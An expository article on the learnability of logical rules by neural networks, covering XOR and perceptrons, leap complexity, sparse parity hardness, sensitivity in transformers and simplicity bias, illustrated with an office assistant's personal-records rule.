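# Which Rules Neural Networks and Reward-Trained Models Learn Easily, and Which They Do Not

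## What does it mean for a neural network to learn a rule?

A neural network is a mathematical function that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as an image or a sentence into an output such as a category or a reply. A training procedure automatically adjusts the weights, step by step, until the outputs on a collection of examples are close to what the developers want. The language models behind chat assistants are trained this way, as are programs that play games or steer robots. Developers often want such a system to follow a rule, and they mostly teach it through examples and feedback instead of programming it in. Networks learn some rules easily this way but barely learn others, including a few that can be written in one line.

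A rule specifies the output or action required when an input meets certain conditions. The conditions concern features, which are properties of the input such as a colour, a topic or the identity of the person asking. For example, an office assistant with access to a filing system might be required to decline a request if it seeks personal records (feature A) and the requester is unauthorised (feature B), unless there is an emergency (feature C).

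AI companies write rules like this. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024) lists "Protect people's privacy" among the rules for the company's models, and in the draft that Virtualization Review (2024) reproduced, the assistant "must not respond to requests for private or sensitive information about people". These rules often have exceptions. The April 2025 version requires the model to obey users and developers unless their instructions fall into specific categories that require refusal or extra caution (OpenAI, 2025).

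Saying that a network has learned a rule can mean that some setting of its weights computes the rule, that training finds such a setting, or that the trained model follows the rule in situations unlike those in its training. Establishing one of these settles very little about the others.

### Labels and rewards

In supervised training, developers supply labelled examples, which pair an input with the correct output, such as the text of a request with the label "decline" or "answer". The network produces an output for each input, and a formula called the loss expresses the gap between that output and the label as a number. Gradient descent then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. This calculation was long the obstacle to training networks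 with several layers. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) gave an efficient way to do it, in which a forward pass computes the outputs and a backward pass carries the error from the output through the earlier layers to calculate the correction for each weight.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. Nobody supplies the correct output. If the assistant hands over a file and receives a reward of zero, the zero doesn't indicate which feature of the request mattered or whether declining would have earned more. As *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out, the model's actions also affect which data it receives next, whereas a fixed set of labelled examples doesn't depend on what the model does.

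A network fits its training cases when its outputs match their labels. It follows the rule when its outputs are also correct on new cases, whatever combination of features they contain. Developers usually check this with held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training set but are not used in training. This check detects plain memorisation but is much worse at detecting that a network has learned a different rule, because combinations of features that are rare in the training set are just as rare in the held-out set.

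### Six logical forms

We can write 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent, and 1 for "decline" and 0 for "answer". Three features then have eight possible combinations, and a rule is a column of eight outputs, one for each combination.

| A | B | C | A AND B | A OR B | A XOR B | Parity of A, B, C | Majority of A, B, C | A AND B, unless C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
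| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

AND (conjunction) holds only when all its parts hold, and OR holds when at least one does. Exclusive or (XOR) holds when exactly one of two parts does. Parity depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even, so XOR is parity with two features. Majority holds when more than half of the parts do. An exception is a feature that cancels a condition that would otherwise apply.

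Parity stands out in the table because changing any single feature always changes the output. Rumelhart and colleagues call it a very difficult problem because the inputs that look most alike need different answers. The exception column differs from plain AND only in the bottom row.

### Can the network represent the rule?

XOR is the historical case of a rule that a network could not represent. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, an early neural network. In its simplest form, with a single layer of adjustable weights, it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. Weights of 1 and 1 with a threshold of 1.5 give AND. Lower the threshold to 0.5 and the same weights give OR. No choice of numbers gives XOR, and the proof is short. Call the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the threshold $t$:

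- With neither feature present the output must be 0, so $t \geq 0$.
- With only the first present it must be 1, so $w_1 > t$.
- With only the second present it must be 1, so $w_2 > t$.
- With both present it must be 0, so $w_1 + w_2 \leq t$.

But if each weight exceeds $t$, their sum exceeds $2t$, which is at least $t$ because $t$ is not negative. That contradicts the last line.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed the limits of such machines, for parity among other functions, in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). Neural networks can compute XOR, as Minsky and Papert knew, though people often retell the book as a proof that they cannot. Rumelhart and colleagues show that it takes only one extra unit, a hidden unit between input and output that comes on only when both features are present and feeds into the output with a weight of −2. When both features are present, the output unit receives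 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off. When only one is present, it receives 1, which exceeds its threshold of 0.5, and it comes on.

Networks with one hidden layer can compute every Boolean function, meaning any function whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. *Understanding Boolean Function Learnability on Deep Neural Networks* (Tavares, Avelar and colleagues, 2020) notes that, in the worst case, the number of hidden units may have to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. This hardly matters for a rule with a handful of features.

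A perceptron with no hidden layer can represent the personal-records rule exactly if it receives A, B and C as inputs, using weights of 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1.5. A language model receives only text, so it has to detect that "can you pull up what we have on Mrs Hale" is a request for personal records before it can apply the rule.

### Can training find it?

If suitable weights exist for a single-layer perceptron, its training procedure finds them after a finite number of mistakes. Networks with hidden layers have no such guarantee. Gradient descent may get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that every small change makes worse even though a better setting exists elsewhere.

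Rumelhart and colleagues trained small networks on XOR hundreds of times, and only two runs failed. In those two, the output stayed at 0.5 for two of the four inputs, and more training only made the weights larger. One successful run took 558 passes through the four inputs. Parity with four features took 2,825 presentations of each of sixteen inputs, roughly twenty times as many presentations in total. These are single runs with different networks, so the ratio is only a rough indication of how fast parity gets harder as features are added.

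A rule that a network can represent may become infeasible to learn as the number of features grows. Suppose the label is the parity of an unknown subset of n features. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network whose size grows only in proportion to n can compute any such parity, but gradient descent cannot reliably find the right one in a number of steps that grows like n², n³ or any other fixed power of n. The proof uses the standard idealisation of gradient descent as a procedure that learns only from averages over the data. *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?* (2018) had already reported that compact solutions for parity exist in deep networks, but that gradient descent did not find them in practice.

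Long rules can still be learnable. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) attributes much of the difference in difficulty to whether individual features in the data correlate with the correct answer, which gives training something to start from. Theorists also measure difficulty by a function's leap, the largest number of new features a network must pick up at once while learning the function step by step. The personal-records rule looks easy by either standard, because A, B and C each correlate with the answer.

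### When a wrong rule fits

The trouble with the personal-records rule comes from how often its conditions occur. Suppose 10% of requests seek personal records, 20% come from unauthorised people, 1% involve an emergency, and the three are independent. Then unauthorised people seek personal records in 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of requests. Of those, 99% involve no emergency, so the rule requires the assistant to decline 1.98% of all requests. The exception applies to 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02% of requests, or one in 5,000.

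The table compares the intended rule with three others that a network might learn instead. The last column shows how well the rules would perform if all eight rows of the truth table were equally common.

| Rule | Requests declined | Agreement with the intended rule | Agreement with all eight combinations equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never decline | 0% | 98.02% | 87.5% |
| Decline if A | 10% | 91.98% | 62.5% |
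| Decline if A and B | 2% | 99.98% | 87.5% |
| Decline if A and B, unless C | 1.98% | 100% | 100% |

An assistant that never declines scores 98%, more than one that has learned only that personal records matter. An assistant that follows "Decline if A and B" scores 99.98% but is wrong in every emergency the exception was written for. Most developers would be very happy with a test score of 99.98%, but it does not show that the network learned the rule.

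More data helps slowly. Among 1,000 random training examples, there is an 82% chance that none contains the exception, and it takes about 15,000 to have a 95% chance of at least one. Without an example of the exception, the rule with it and the rule without it fit the training set equally well. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call this underspecification: many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Which one the network ends up with then depends on the learner, particularly its simplicity bias, the tendency to adopt the simpler of the rules that fit. They also argue that a few examples that distinguish the rules may not be enough, because a heuristic that complies on most training inputs can be much simpler than the full specification.

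Assuming independence is convenient but probably wrong. Real emergencies might well bring more unauthorised people asking for records, which would make the exception more frequent. The numbers would change, but a rule could still score very well while failing on whichever combination stayed rare.

Tavares and colleagues trained networks on large Boolean formulas that encode graph-colouring problems. The hardest class had 100 formulas with 500 variables each. Mean accuracy on held-out examples in this class was 99.79%, but the networks reached 100% on only 26 of the formulas. Even in those 26 cases, the network may not have learned the whole formula, because the examples tested were a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The XOR experiments of 1985 avoided this problem only because their four training inputs were all the possible inputs.

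### Does the model act on the rule in unfamiliar situations?

A situation is out-of-distribution when it is unlike those in training. A network that learned the wrong rule will often fail in such situations. But a model can fail even when the right rule, or the information that rule requires, is demonstrably available to it.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model from 2024, could tell if all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The prompt spelled out the procedure: assume yes, scan from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. These instructions improved the model's accuracy on short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on longer ones. Newer models may well succeed on longer sequences, so the exact length at which this one failed matters little.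 But a model can have a correct description of a rule and still not apply it consistently. Small changes to an input can matter as much as its length. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) documents networks that interpret a string correctly and then fail on a minor modification of it.

A network can also fail to act on a relevant feature that is present inside it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested the language model Qwen 2.5 7B on medical cases written by physicians, some of them hazardous. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity ranked a hazardous case above a benign one about 98% of the time, but the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper reports a 53-point gap, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the first measures ranking and the second measures detection. The classifier's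 success also does not prove that the network uses the feature. Still, the model failed to flag more than half the hazards even though its internal activity distinguished them well. The equivalent for the office assistant would be a network that internally separates emergencies from ordinary requests but declines both.

### Measuring how hard a rule is

Researchers compare how easily networks learn different rules by the number of examples needed, the number of training steps, and the share of training runs that succeed from different random starting weights. A rule can be easy by one measure but hard by another. XOR has only four possible examples, yet one network needed hundreds of passes through them, and two runs out of hundreds never learned the rule.

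None of the three can distinguish the intended rule from a close rival if the test set contains too few cases where the two rules give different answers. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on those cases separately. A random sample of 10,000 office requests contains about two emergencies of the relevant kind. On a test of 200 requests in which A, B and C all hold, "decline if A and B" would score 0% and the intended rule 100%.

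## Which logical structures are hard for gradient descent to learn?

Suppose a network receives 100 features of each request, and the correct output depends on only two of them. Gradient descent has to identify those two. If each one correlates with the output on its own, their weights start to grow immediately. This happens when the rule is A AND B but not when it is A XOR B, although both rules use the same two features and are equally short. Theorists make the difference precise by writing each rule as a sum of products, called its Fourier expansion.

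### Rules as sums of products

Write +1 for a feature that is present and −1 for one that is absent, and keep 1 for "decline" and 0 for "answer". The expression (1 + a)/2 then equals 1 when feature A is present and 0 when it is absent. Multiplying two such expressions gives AND:

$$\frac{(1+a)(1+b)}{4} = \frac{1}{4}\,(1 + a + b + ab)$$

An exception needs an expression that equals 1 when C is absent, which is (1 − c)/2. The personal-records rule, "A and B, unless C", therefore becomes

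$$\frac{(1+a)(1+b)(1-c)}{8} = \frac{1}{8}\,(1 + a + b - c + ab - ac - bc - abc)$$

XOR is (1 − ab)/2, because ab equals −1 exactly when one feature is present and the other is absent. The formula has no term in a or b alone. Parity over more features is likewise one half plus or minus half the product of all the features.

Every Boolean rule has exactly one expansion of this kind. When all combinations of features are equally common, a product's coefficient (the number in front of it) is the average of the output times that product, so it measures how strongly the output and the product correlate. Under the AND rule, the output is 1 in half of the cases with feature A present and in none of the cases with A absent. The coefficient of a is half the difference between those two fractions, which is 1/4. Under XOR, the output is 1 in half of the cases whether or not A is present, so the coefficient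 of a is 0.

Each feature of a conjunction gives some information about the output by itself, but the features of a parity give none until all of them are considered together. With a parity of five features, the output is still 1 exactly half the time when any four of them are known.

Some papers use +1 and −1 for the output as well. For example, *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) writes two-way AND as (ab + a + b − 1)/2. This doubles the coefficients and changes the constant, but the formula still contains the same products.

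### Staircases and leaps

A feature that does not correlate with the output by itself can still be easy to learn if it appears in a product with a feature the network has already learned. One example is z₂ in the function z₁ + z₁z₂. Once the network responds to z₁, it can treat the cases with z₁ present separately from the rest, and z₂ correlates with the output within each group.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this into a measure of difficulty, the leap. To calculate it, list the products that have non-zero coefficients and put them in some order. For each product, count the features that no earlier product contained. The largest count is the biggest jump in that order, and the leap is the smallest value that any order can achieve. Three of their examples show how it works:

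- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 1. Each product adds one new feature, like a step on a staircase.
- z₁ + z₂ + z₂z₃z₄ has leap 2. The first two features are available singly, but z₃ and z₄ only occur together.
- z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄ has leap 3. Whichever product comes first, it brings in three features at once.

A function has the merged-staircase property if its products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature, that is, if its leap is 1. The same three theorists introduced the property in *The merged-staircase property* (2022) as a necessary and nearly sufficient condition for ordinary networks to learn a function in a number of steps proportional to d, the number of input features.

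AND, OR and majority have leap 1, because each of their features has its own term. A parity of k features has leap k.

### How learning time grows with the leap

Abbe and colleagues study stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each example or small batch of examples instead of averaging over the whole training set. They conjecture that when a function depends on a few of d features, total learning time grows as d to the power max(leap, 2). The number of steps grows as d to the power max(leap − 1, 1), and each step takes an amount of computation proportional to d. With 100 features, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the conjecture gives:

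| Leap | Training steps | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 100,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

When the number of irrelevant features doubles, a rule with leap 1 takes about twice as many steps to learn, while a rule with leap 5 takes sixteen times as many.

The exponent comes from the size of the gradient at the start of training. A hidden unit with random weights responds slightly to every combination of features, so even a parity produces some gradient. For a product of k of the d features, this gradient is of order $d^{-(k-1)/2}$ for the weights of relevant features and $d^{-(k+1)/2}$ for the others. With four relevant features out of 100, these are about 0.001 and 0.00001. Detecting a signal of size s despite the random variation between examples takes about 1/s² examples. For a signal of 0.001, that is a million, or 100³, which matches the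 conjectured number of steps.

They also trained a network with 300 hidden units on 100 features, using a target whose products contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 features, each including all the features in the one before. The test error fell in stages, with long flat stretches in between. The network learned the first feature in roughly d steps, the next two groups of four in about d³ steps each, and the last group of five in about d⁴.

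The proof covers much less than the conjecture. It applies to sums of nested products like the one in the experiment, with inputs that follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution instead of taking the values +1 and −1. It also requires a modified SGD that trains the first layer before the second and adds a step to keep the weights within bounds. For +1 and −1 inputs, Abbe and colleagues proved that a method that learns only from noisy averages of the output multiplied by some function of the input needs at least on the order of $d^{\text{leap}}$ such averages.

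The conjecture also exempts a set of "degenerate" coefficients, which randomly chosen coefficients would almost never fall into. But the coefficients of logical rules aren't randomly chosen. In a conjunction they all have the same size, so the conjecture does not strictly guarantee anything about a particular conjunction. It probably holds for conjunctions anyway, because each of their features has a signal of its own.

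The exponent is the same for AND and two-way XOR. AND has leap 1 and XOR has leap 2, but max(leap, 2) is 2 for both, and both need a number of steps roughly proportional to d. Any difference between them is in constants and logarithmic factors. Large differences begin only with parities of three features.

### Why a nearly correct guess doesn't help with parity

Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. If the correct rule is the parity of five features, a guess that gets four of them right is 50% accurate, the same as a guess that gets none right. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five features out of 100, and a learner that relies on correlations cannot get gradually closer to the right one.

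The statistical-query model turns this into a lower bound. In this model, which Michael Kearns introduced, the learner never sees individual examples. It asks for the average of some function of the input and the label, and the answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the squared correlations between one query and all possible parities add up to at most 1, so each query can rule out at most 1/τ² of them, or 10,000 when τ is 0.01. Ruling out 75 million candidates therefore takes at least about 7,500 queries, and estimating each average that accurately takes around 10,000 examples. If the number of relevant features is also unknown, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates and the learner needs about 10²⁶ queries. The full theorem, which *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (2024) attributes to Blum and colleagues (1994), also covers queries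 that are not simple correlations. That paper gives the same scaling, with the number of queries growing at least as 2ᵐτ² for m features.

A few dozen examples usually contain enough information, in principle, to single out one of the 75 million candidates, because each label halves the number that remain. A fast algorithm can also find the right one. If features and labels are written as 0 and 1, each example of a parity is a linear equation in which 1 + 1 = 0, and the unknowns record which features belong to the subset. Slightly more than 100 examples usually determine 100 unknowns, and ordinary elimination of variables solves the equations. But this method requires the exact labels of individual examples, which an average does not preserve, and it fails if some labels are wrong. Researchers believe that no algorithm can learn sparse parities quickly from noisy labels.

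*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out two gaps between these bounds and real training. The bounds allow the errors in the answers to be chosen adversarially, whereas SGD uses an unbiased random estimate of the gradient. They also concern a whole family of parities, so they leave open whether one particular parity is hard. The paper proves a hardness result for a single fixed parity and networks with one hidden layer. It also notes that SGD can learn any parity with a contrived network whose initial weights make training carry out the elimination algorithm. Nobody trains such networks in practice. Furman and colleagues note a related limit of their result on parities, which guarantees that some hard targets exist but doesn't rule out that gradient descent can learn most targets efficiently.

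A network can also learn in far fewer training steps if it is very large or its gradient is accurate enough. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) constructs a network that identifies any parity of k features from a single gradient, by giving every possible set of k − 1 features its own small group of hidden units. For five features out of 100, this takes about 19.6 million hidden units. In the same paper, a single unit suffices if the gradient is accurate enough to resolve a specified gap between its responses.

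### Sparse parity in experiments

Ordinary networks do learn small parities. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested parities of two, three and four features on inputs with 10, 20 and 30 features. The tests covered fifteen network configurations, three ways to choose the initial weights, three loss functions and batches of between 1 and 1,024 examples. In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps for at least one learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights). This criterion is generous, and the hardest case, four features out of 30, had only 27,405 possible subsets. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also succeeded, but needed batches of at least 16 examples.

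In most of these networks the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell abruptly. Barak and colleagues' analysis shows that the gradient is slightly larger for the relevant features from the beginning, so the weights on those features grow steadily while the error barely changes. Their experiments also suggest that SGD does not find the right subset by random search. Random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs succeeded near the start, and the time to success depended mainly on the initial weights rather than on which examples the network received.

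In one idealised network, the error stays at 49% or more for almost the whole time before the network reaches the solution. An experimenter who stops training during that period would conclude that the network cannot learn the rule. Training time also grew more steeply as the number of features increased, so larger inputs take longer to learn than these small cases suggest. In a later paper, *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024), a variant of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient component matches the theoretical limit.

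### Conjunctions of many features

A conjunction of many features can be hard to learn even though it has leap 1. The expansion of a conjunction of k features has 2ᵏ products, each with a coefficient of magnitude 2⁻ᵏ. The signal through each feature is 1/4 for two features, 1/1,024 for ten, and about one in a million for twenty. It shrinks because the conjunction holds in only one of 2ᵏ equally common combinations, so a learner needs roughly 2ᵏ examples to get one positive case.

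The conjecture on leaps leaves this out because it treats k as fixed while d grows, which makes 2ᵏ a constant. Even so, a long conjunction is far easier than a parity of the same length. With ten relevant features out of 100, the conjunction needs a few thousand examples before positive cases appear in useful numbers, whereas the parity is conjectured to need 100⁹ steps, or 10¹⁸.

If a conjunction involves a fixed fraction of all the features, its signal shrinks exponentially as the input grows. *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) proves that a very small attention network can learn such a conjunction in one gradient step, but only if training also supplies the intermediate Boolean value. We can infer little from this result about training on final outputs alone.

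### When the assumptions fail

The theory of leaps assumes that every feature is present half the time, independently of the others. Real features are rarely so balanced. If A and B are each independently present in 10% of requests, then exactly one of them is present in 90% of requests with A and 10% of requests without it. Each feature on its own is therefore strongly correlated with XOR, the kind of correlation that Malach and Shalev-Shwartz emphasised in *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*. For a parity of k such features, the difference between the two percentages is 0.8 to the power k − 1, which is still 41 percentage points with five features. If each feature is present 45% of the time, the difference with five features is only 0.01 points.

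But this kind of imbalance makes conjunctions harder to learn. If five independent features are each present in 10% of requests, all five occur together in one request out of 100,000. A safety rule is more likely to be a conjunction of uncommon conditions than a parity, so it may well be harder to learn from real data than the balanced case suggests.

Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, showed that the hard cases are unusual. If they shift the average of each input by a random amount, a two-layer network can, with high probability, learn any function of a few features from about d² examples, whatever its leap. The number of examples needed rises steeply as the shifts get smaller, and with very small shifts it returns to the number needed for balanced inputs. In their experiment, with 50 features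 and a target containing products of one, three and six of them, the flat stretches in the error curve gradually disappeared as the shifts grew.

For any fixed set of feature averages, some functions remain hard to learn. An example is a product in which each feature has its average subtracted. With two or more unbalanced features, this product takes more than two values, so it is not a logical rule. The example is therefore somewhat less worrying here, although hard logical rules may still exist. The proof also simplifies training by adjusting the first layer only once.

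The order of the examples can also help. If two consecutive inputs differ in one feature and the label changes, that feature must be relevant. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) proves that when inputs change gradually in a random walk, SGD with a suitable loss can learn functions of k features from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, even for parities. Gradient descent with large batches and standard losses does not get this benefit. Pairs of examples that differ in one feature, such as two requests that differ only in whether there is an emergency, provide the same kind of information, but the theorem does not cover them.

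A further assumption is that the network uses each example once, but in practice developers often go through their data several times. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the number of examples needed then grows only as $d^{\max(\text{leap}/2,\,1)}$. For a leap of 5 with 100 features, this would reduce the number from 100 million to 100,000. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) gives one reason repetition helps. After one step on an example, the weights already depend on its label, so the gradient of a second step on the same example depends on the label in a more complicated way than simple correlation. Parity remains hard even with repetition. For the Gaussian counterpart of an r-way parity, *The Generative Leap* (2025) gives an efficient method that needs about $d^{r/2}$ examples, and shows that this is the best possible within a broad class of algorithms.

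Changing the loss can greatly reduce the number of queries a learner needs, but not for logical rules. In *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024) take four features and add up the products of every three of them. Learning this sum takes on the order of d³ queries with the usual squared loss, but on the order of d with the absolute loss, which is the unsquared distance between output and label. The sum equals 4 only when all four features are present, so a learner that can isolate this value finds a signal in each feature. The squared loss uses the label only in proportion to its size, and the contributions of the different values cancel out. A logical rule has only two possible outputs, so there is no third value to isolate. Joshi and colleagues show that the two kinds of query are equally powerful for such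 rules, so another loss cannot lower the exponent for parity.

A small leap makes a function easy to learn only if the number of relevant features is also small. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) gives the counterexample of a function that adds the sum of all d features to the product of half of them. Its leap is 1 because each feature appears on its own in the sum, but the product is still a parity of d/2 features, which is very hard for gradient methods to learn.

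Finally, in the theory each feature is a separate input, whereas a language model has to extract features from text, which can change the leap. Suppose the office has two departments and a requester is unauthorised if the file belongs to the other department. "Unauthorised" is then the XOR of the requester's department and the file's department. In terms of these inputs, the rule "decline if the request is for personal records and the requester is unauthorised" has leap 2, although it looks like a plain conjunction. Features that depend on whether two things match tend to have this structure.

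### Sensitivity

Leap measures how hard it is to find the relevant features, but a function may be hard to learn even when no search is needed. A statistical-query learner needs no queries to learn the parity of all the inputs, yet *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* notes that gradient methods learn it no more easily in practice than parities of fewer features.

A second measure, average sensitivity, helps explain this for transformers. It is the number of features in an input that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. The table gives both measures for four rules on inputs with 101 features.

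| Rule | Leap | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AND of 5 features | 1 | 0.31 |
| Parity of 5 features | 5 | 5 |
| Majority of all 101 | 1 | about 8 |
| Parity of all 101 | 101 | 101 |

The two measures rank the rules differently. A parity of five features has a high leap but a low sensitivity compared with the maximum of 101, and transformers learn such sparse parities. The theory of leaps doesn't properly cover the last row, since it assumes few relevant features.

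*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces the difficulty to attention, the central operation transformers use to combine information, which takes a weighted average over all positions in the input. In an average over n positions, each position normally has an influence of about 1/n. Flipping a single feature in a long input therefore barely changes the average, but if the model is computing a parity that includes that feature, its output has to flip.

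Transformers can compensate through layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a set of internal values and divides the result by their spread. If the spread is tiny, this magnifies small differences. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for weights of a given size, the average squared magnification needed to compute parity grows roughly as the square root of the input length. Computing majority requires no such growth on average, but it does require it on inputs where the two sides are almost tied.

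A network that relies on strong magnification is fragile, because a slight change to its weights alters the tiny spread it magnifies, and so changes the output. Hahn and Rofin prove that on very long inputs, even an arbitrarily small random change to the weights changes a +1 or −1 output by an average squared amount of at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a term that is negligible in wide networks. This ratio is 1 for parity, which is as large a change as if every output dropped to zero. For a rule with a fixed number of relevant features, the ratio approaches zero as the input gets longer. Some weights do compute parity, but almost all the settings around them are wrong, so gradient descent rarely reaches them. This also explains why a transformer that has learned parity on short inputs tends to fail on longer ones. Recurrent networks, which read the input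 one position at a time and update an internal state, learn parity easily and still get it right on longer inputs.

In experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 positions, transformers trained on parity became steadily more fragile as input length increased. Fragility was orders of magnitude lower for majority and for a rule that returned the first feature, and it hardly increased with length. During training on parity with 25 positions, fragility rose sharply when the loss fell to zero. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites later work by Vasudeva and colleagues that found a similar pattern for functions with more than two values: lower sensitivity went with greater robustness and less fragile solutions.

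The theorems are limited to very long inputs, and they address which solutions are fragile rather than how training proceeds. They also apply to encoders, transformers in which every position can use the whole input, whereas most chat models are decoders, in which each position can use only earlier ones. The difficulty largely disappears when the model is allowed to write down intermediate results. An ordinary policy rule that depends on a handful of features has low sensitivity, even if it contains an XOR.

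Sensitivity also affects which rule a transformer learns when more than one rule fits the training examples. Hahn and Rofin generated random rules on ten features, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and then had the transformers label all 1,024. The rules the transformers learned were less sensitive than the true ones, and the difference was greater with smaller training sets.

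## Which rule does a network adopt when several fit the examples?

Even the largest of Hahn and Rofin's training sets left 512 inputs unlabeled, so 2⁵¹² different rules fit it perfectly. The transformers' preference for less sensitive rules therefore came from the learner, not the labels, and is an instance of simplicity bias.

Researchers do not agree on what makes a rule simple. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several definitions, including ones based on the number of straight pieces in the boundary between two classes, the length of the shortest program that computes the rule, and the size of the smallest network that can learn it. These measures probably rank most natural rules similarly, but they can rank artificial ones differently.

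Simplicity bias causes errors when the simplest rule that fits relies on a shortcut, an unintended feature that predicts the right answer in training but not elsewhere. If most training photographs of water birds show water, a network can classify the birds by the background. It will then misclassify a duck on a lawn.

### Why simple rules might win

One explanation is that most settings of the weights compute simple functions. For example, suppose a single unit has two features, A and B, each coded as +1 or −1, and its two weights and threshold are drawn at random from the same bell curve centred on zero. Six of the rules it can compute ignore at least one feature: always decline, never decline, and the four that follow A, B or their opposites. Each of these six comes up in 10.8% of draws, compared with 4.4% for each of the eight rules of the AND or OR type. XOR never comes up.

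*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) credits Valle-Pérez and colleagues with showing a similar imbalance in deep networks. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work that found the bias toward simple rules in networks with random weights and traced it to the functions that hidden units apply to their inputs. On this account, simple rules take up most of the space of weights that fit the data, so almost any search would find one and the use of gradient descent hardly matters.

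A different explanation is that networks learn simple features first, because features that correlate with the output on their own start with larger gradients. Deep transformers also usually learn interactions among few inputs before interactions among many, according to work cited in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). If a simple feature is enough to fit the training set, training may end before the network learns anything else.

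Gradient starvation, unlike learning order alone, explains why longer training often fails to teach a network the other features. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the size of the correction from each example is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the network gives the correct label. If an easy feature raises that probability from 50% to 99%, that difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, and the network has to learn every other feature from corrections one-fiftieth as large.

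*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrated the effect with points in a plane and a network of 500 hidden units. In one arrangement, the network used both coordinates to separate two classes. After the points were shifted slightly, a straight line could separate the classes by their horizontal coordinate alone, and the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not change this.

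### Predictivity and ease of extraction

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how reliably a feature indicates the training label (its predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it from the input (its availability). At the office, the word "confidential" is easy to detect but might match the correct decision in only 80% of requests. Whether the requester is authorised predicts the decision much better, but the network may have to compare two departments to determine it.

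The two properties can conflict, and experiments from 2020 to 2023 varied them separately. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built inputs from one simple feature, on which a single cut-off separates the two classes, and 49 complex features, on which the classes alternate in five bands. Every feature predicted the label perfectly. After training, scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones had no effect. The result was the same with 249 complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy with the complex ones, which shows that they could learn them.

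They repeated this with images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Four types of image network relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. Neither combining several networks nor training on inputs altered to cause errors helped. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, on the same task, a method based on the dominant components of a network can find networks that do use the vehicle half.

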